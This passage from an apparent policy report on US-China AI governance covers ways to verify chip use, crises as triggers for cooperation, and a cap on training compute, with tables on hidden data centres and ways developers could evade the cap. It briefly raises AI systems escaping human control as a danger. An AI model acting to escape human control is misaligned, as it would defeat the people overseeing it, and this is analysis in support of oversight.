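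| **Checking their use** | Site inspections, cloud billing records | Recognising AI training when the owner tries to disguise it | Counting operations on the chip, proof of what a developer trained |
| **Stopping violations** | Export controls, cutting off cloud customers | Limits on the size of clusters | Off-switches built into chips |

The methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners trying to deceive it. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip controls and another 4 years to get them into wide use. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, which would make the controls harder to impose. This resembles the dilemma of whether to regulate early or late that Rabitz described for nuclear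 power.

Governments could start verifying an agreement before all of this is in place. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify one, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide a violation. If inspectors at a known site couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could also have the site's power cut off. It is easier to verify that chips are shut down than to supervise their use, but a shutdown also prevents everything else the chips could do.

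### If disbelief in the danger is the obstacle

Governments act on the danger they perceive. The research organisation RAND models the AGI race by assuming that states weigh the perceived benefits of getting there first against the perceived risks. If doubt about those risks keeps the United States and China from limiting AI, they need evidence that both trust. Chinese and American scientists already discuss AI risks at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could also provide evidence once the two governments decide what they must report. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, so useful reporting has to start with companies.

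However, evidence that an AI model is dangerous can also show that it is powerful. If testers find that a model can shut down an electricity grid, one official may want to limit such models and another may want to buy one.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that evidence will be enough. They argue that serious cooperation may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging, and they compare three earlier crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered at once, and governments responded with new rules on bank capital and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but few new international arrangements. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, yet governments disputed its origin, blamed one another and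 built little that would help in the next pandemic.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, people trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. They acknowledge that commitments on climate change do not yet match the problem. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

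They are also too generous in counting Chernobyl as a success, because the safety rules that followed it were weak. A shock can also intensify a race. Five months after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the 1963 test ban, but the Soviet Union also greatly expanded its missile force in the years that followed.

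The two-state example shows how a crisis could have both effects. With a = 10, b = 2 and h = 3, the threshold for restraint was 0.69. If a crisis convinced governments that the harm was three times as large (h = 9) and the lead was worth four times as much (a = 40), the threshold would fall only slightly, to 0.67. A failure that shows an AI system to be uncontrollable is therefore more likely to encourage restraint than an attack that shows how well AI works as a weapon.

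A crisis may also come too late. Hospitals recovered from WannaCry, but people might not be able to recover from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that had escaped human control. Even after a survivable crisis, governments could use only the methods available at the time. If it happened in 2028, they could send inspectors to data centres but probably could not rely on secure meters inside the chips.

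The argument is more convincing as a reason to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on unacceptable uses of AI and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They note that a draft of the HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol existed years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. The July attack on Hugging Face, a small test for governments, was followed by company pauses and an incident channel, but no binding limit.

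### A cap on the largest training runs

A cap would ban training runs that use more than a set number of computing operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors a cap over a ban on dangerous abilities because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, while computation can be measured before a model exists.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed caps on the number of operations used to train an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest, 10²⁴. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, and the other two proposals set the cap at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so either of the two lower caps would ban training another model on that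 scale.

The choice of cap determines what inspectors have to find. The following table shows how long a hidden data centre would take to exceed each cap. The times are for chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the chip's maximum.

| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Chance of finding the site |
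|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years | Low, because its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | High, because it is difficult to hide |

The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, who report that software searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a determined state might hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Existing methods could therefore give reasonable confidence in compliance with a cap of 10²⁷, but not with one of 10²⁴.

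A high cap would be easy to check at first, but harder as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved each year, for example, the cap would have to fall to a tenth of its original level in a little over three years to keep blocking that ability. The smallest site that could exceed the cap within a month would then be a tenth of the size too. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the cap regularly, using tests of what smaller models can do.

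Developers could also split a training run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds of chips for this reason. Limiting how fast chips exchange data would make large runs harder while letting companies serve customers with existing models, but new training methods need to exchange much less data. A developer could also train an oversized model in secret and use it to train a smaller, legal one, or get more from a legal model by giving it more computation after release.

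American companies would probably lose the most from a cap on the size of training runs, because they have the most chips and could otherwise train the largest models. Nvidia and the investors paying for new data centres would lose too. Chinese companies could keep catching up until they reached the cap. But if the cap were lower than past American runs and companies kept their existing models, the American lead would remain, so negotiators would also have to decide what happens to old models. Countries with no frontier developer would give up little directly, though they might have to wait longer for better models.

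The advantage view predicts that Washington will refuse any cap that removes its lead, and that if the two governments agree on a cap, it will be too high to block any model either plans to train soon. The verification view also predicts a high cap at first, because inspectors could not check a lower one. The two views differ on what happens as verification methods improve. If checking is the main obstacle, governments would accept lower caps even though AI remains valuable. If advantage is the main obstacle, they would find new reasons to refuse, as some American senators did over the complete nuclear test ban.

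On the danger view, the cap depends mostly on what the two governments come to believe. If both thought the next generation of models would probably escape human control, they might accept a low cap before good inspections existed, because neither would expect to benefit from breaking it. If only one believed this, it would still need inspectors, because the other might expect to benefit from breaking the cap.
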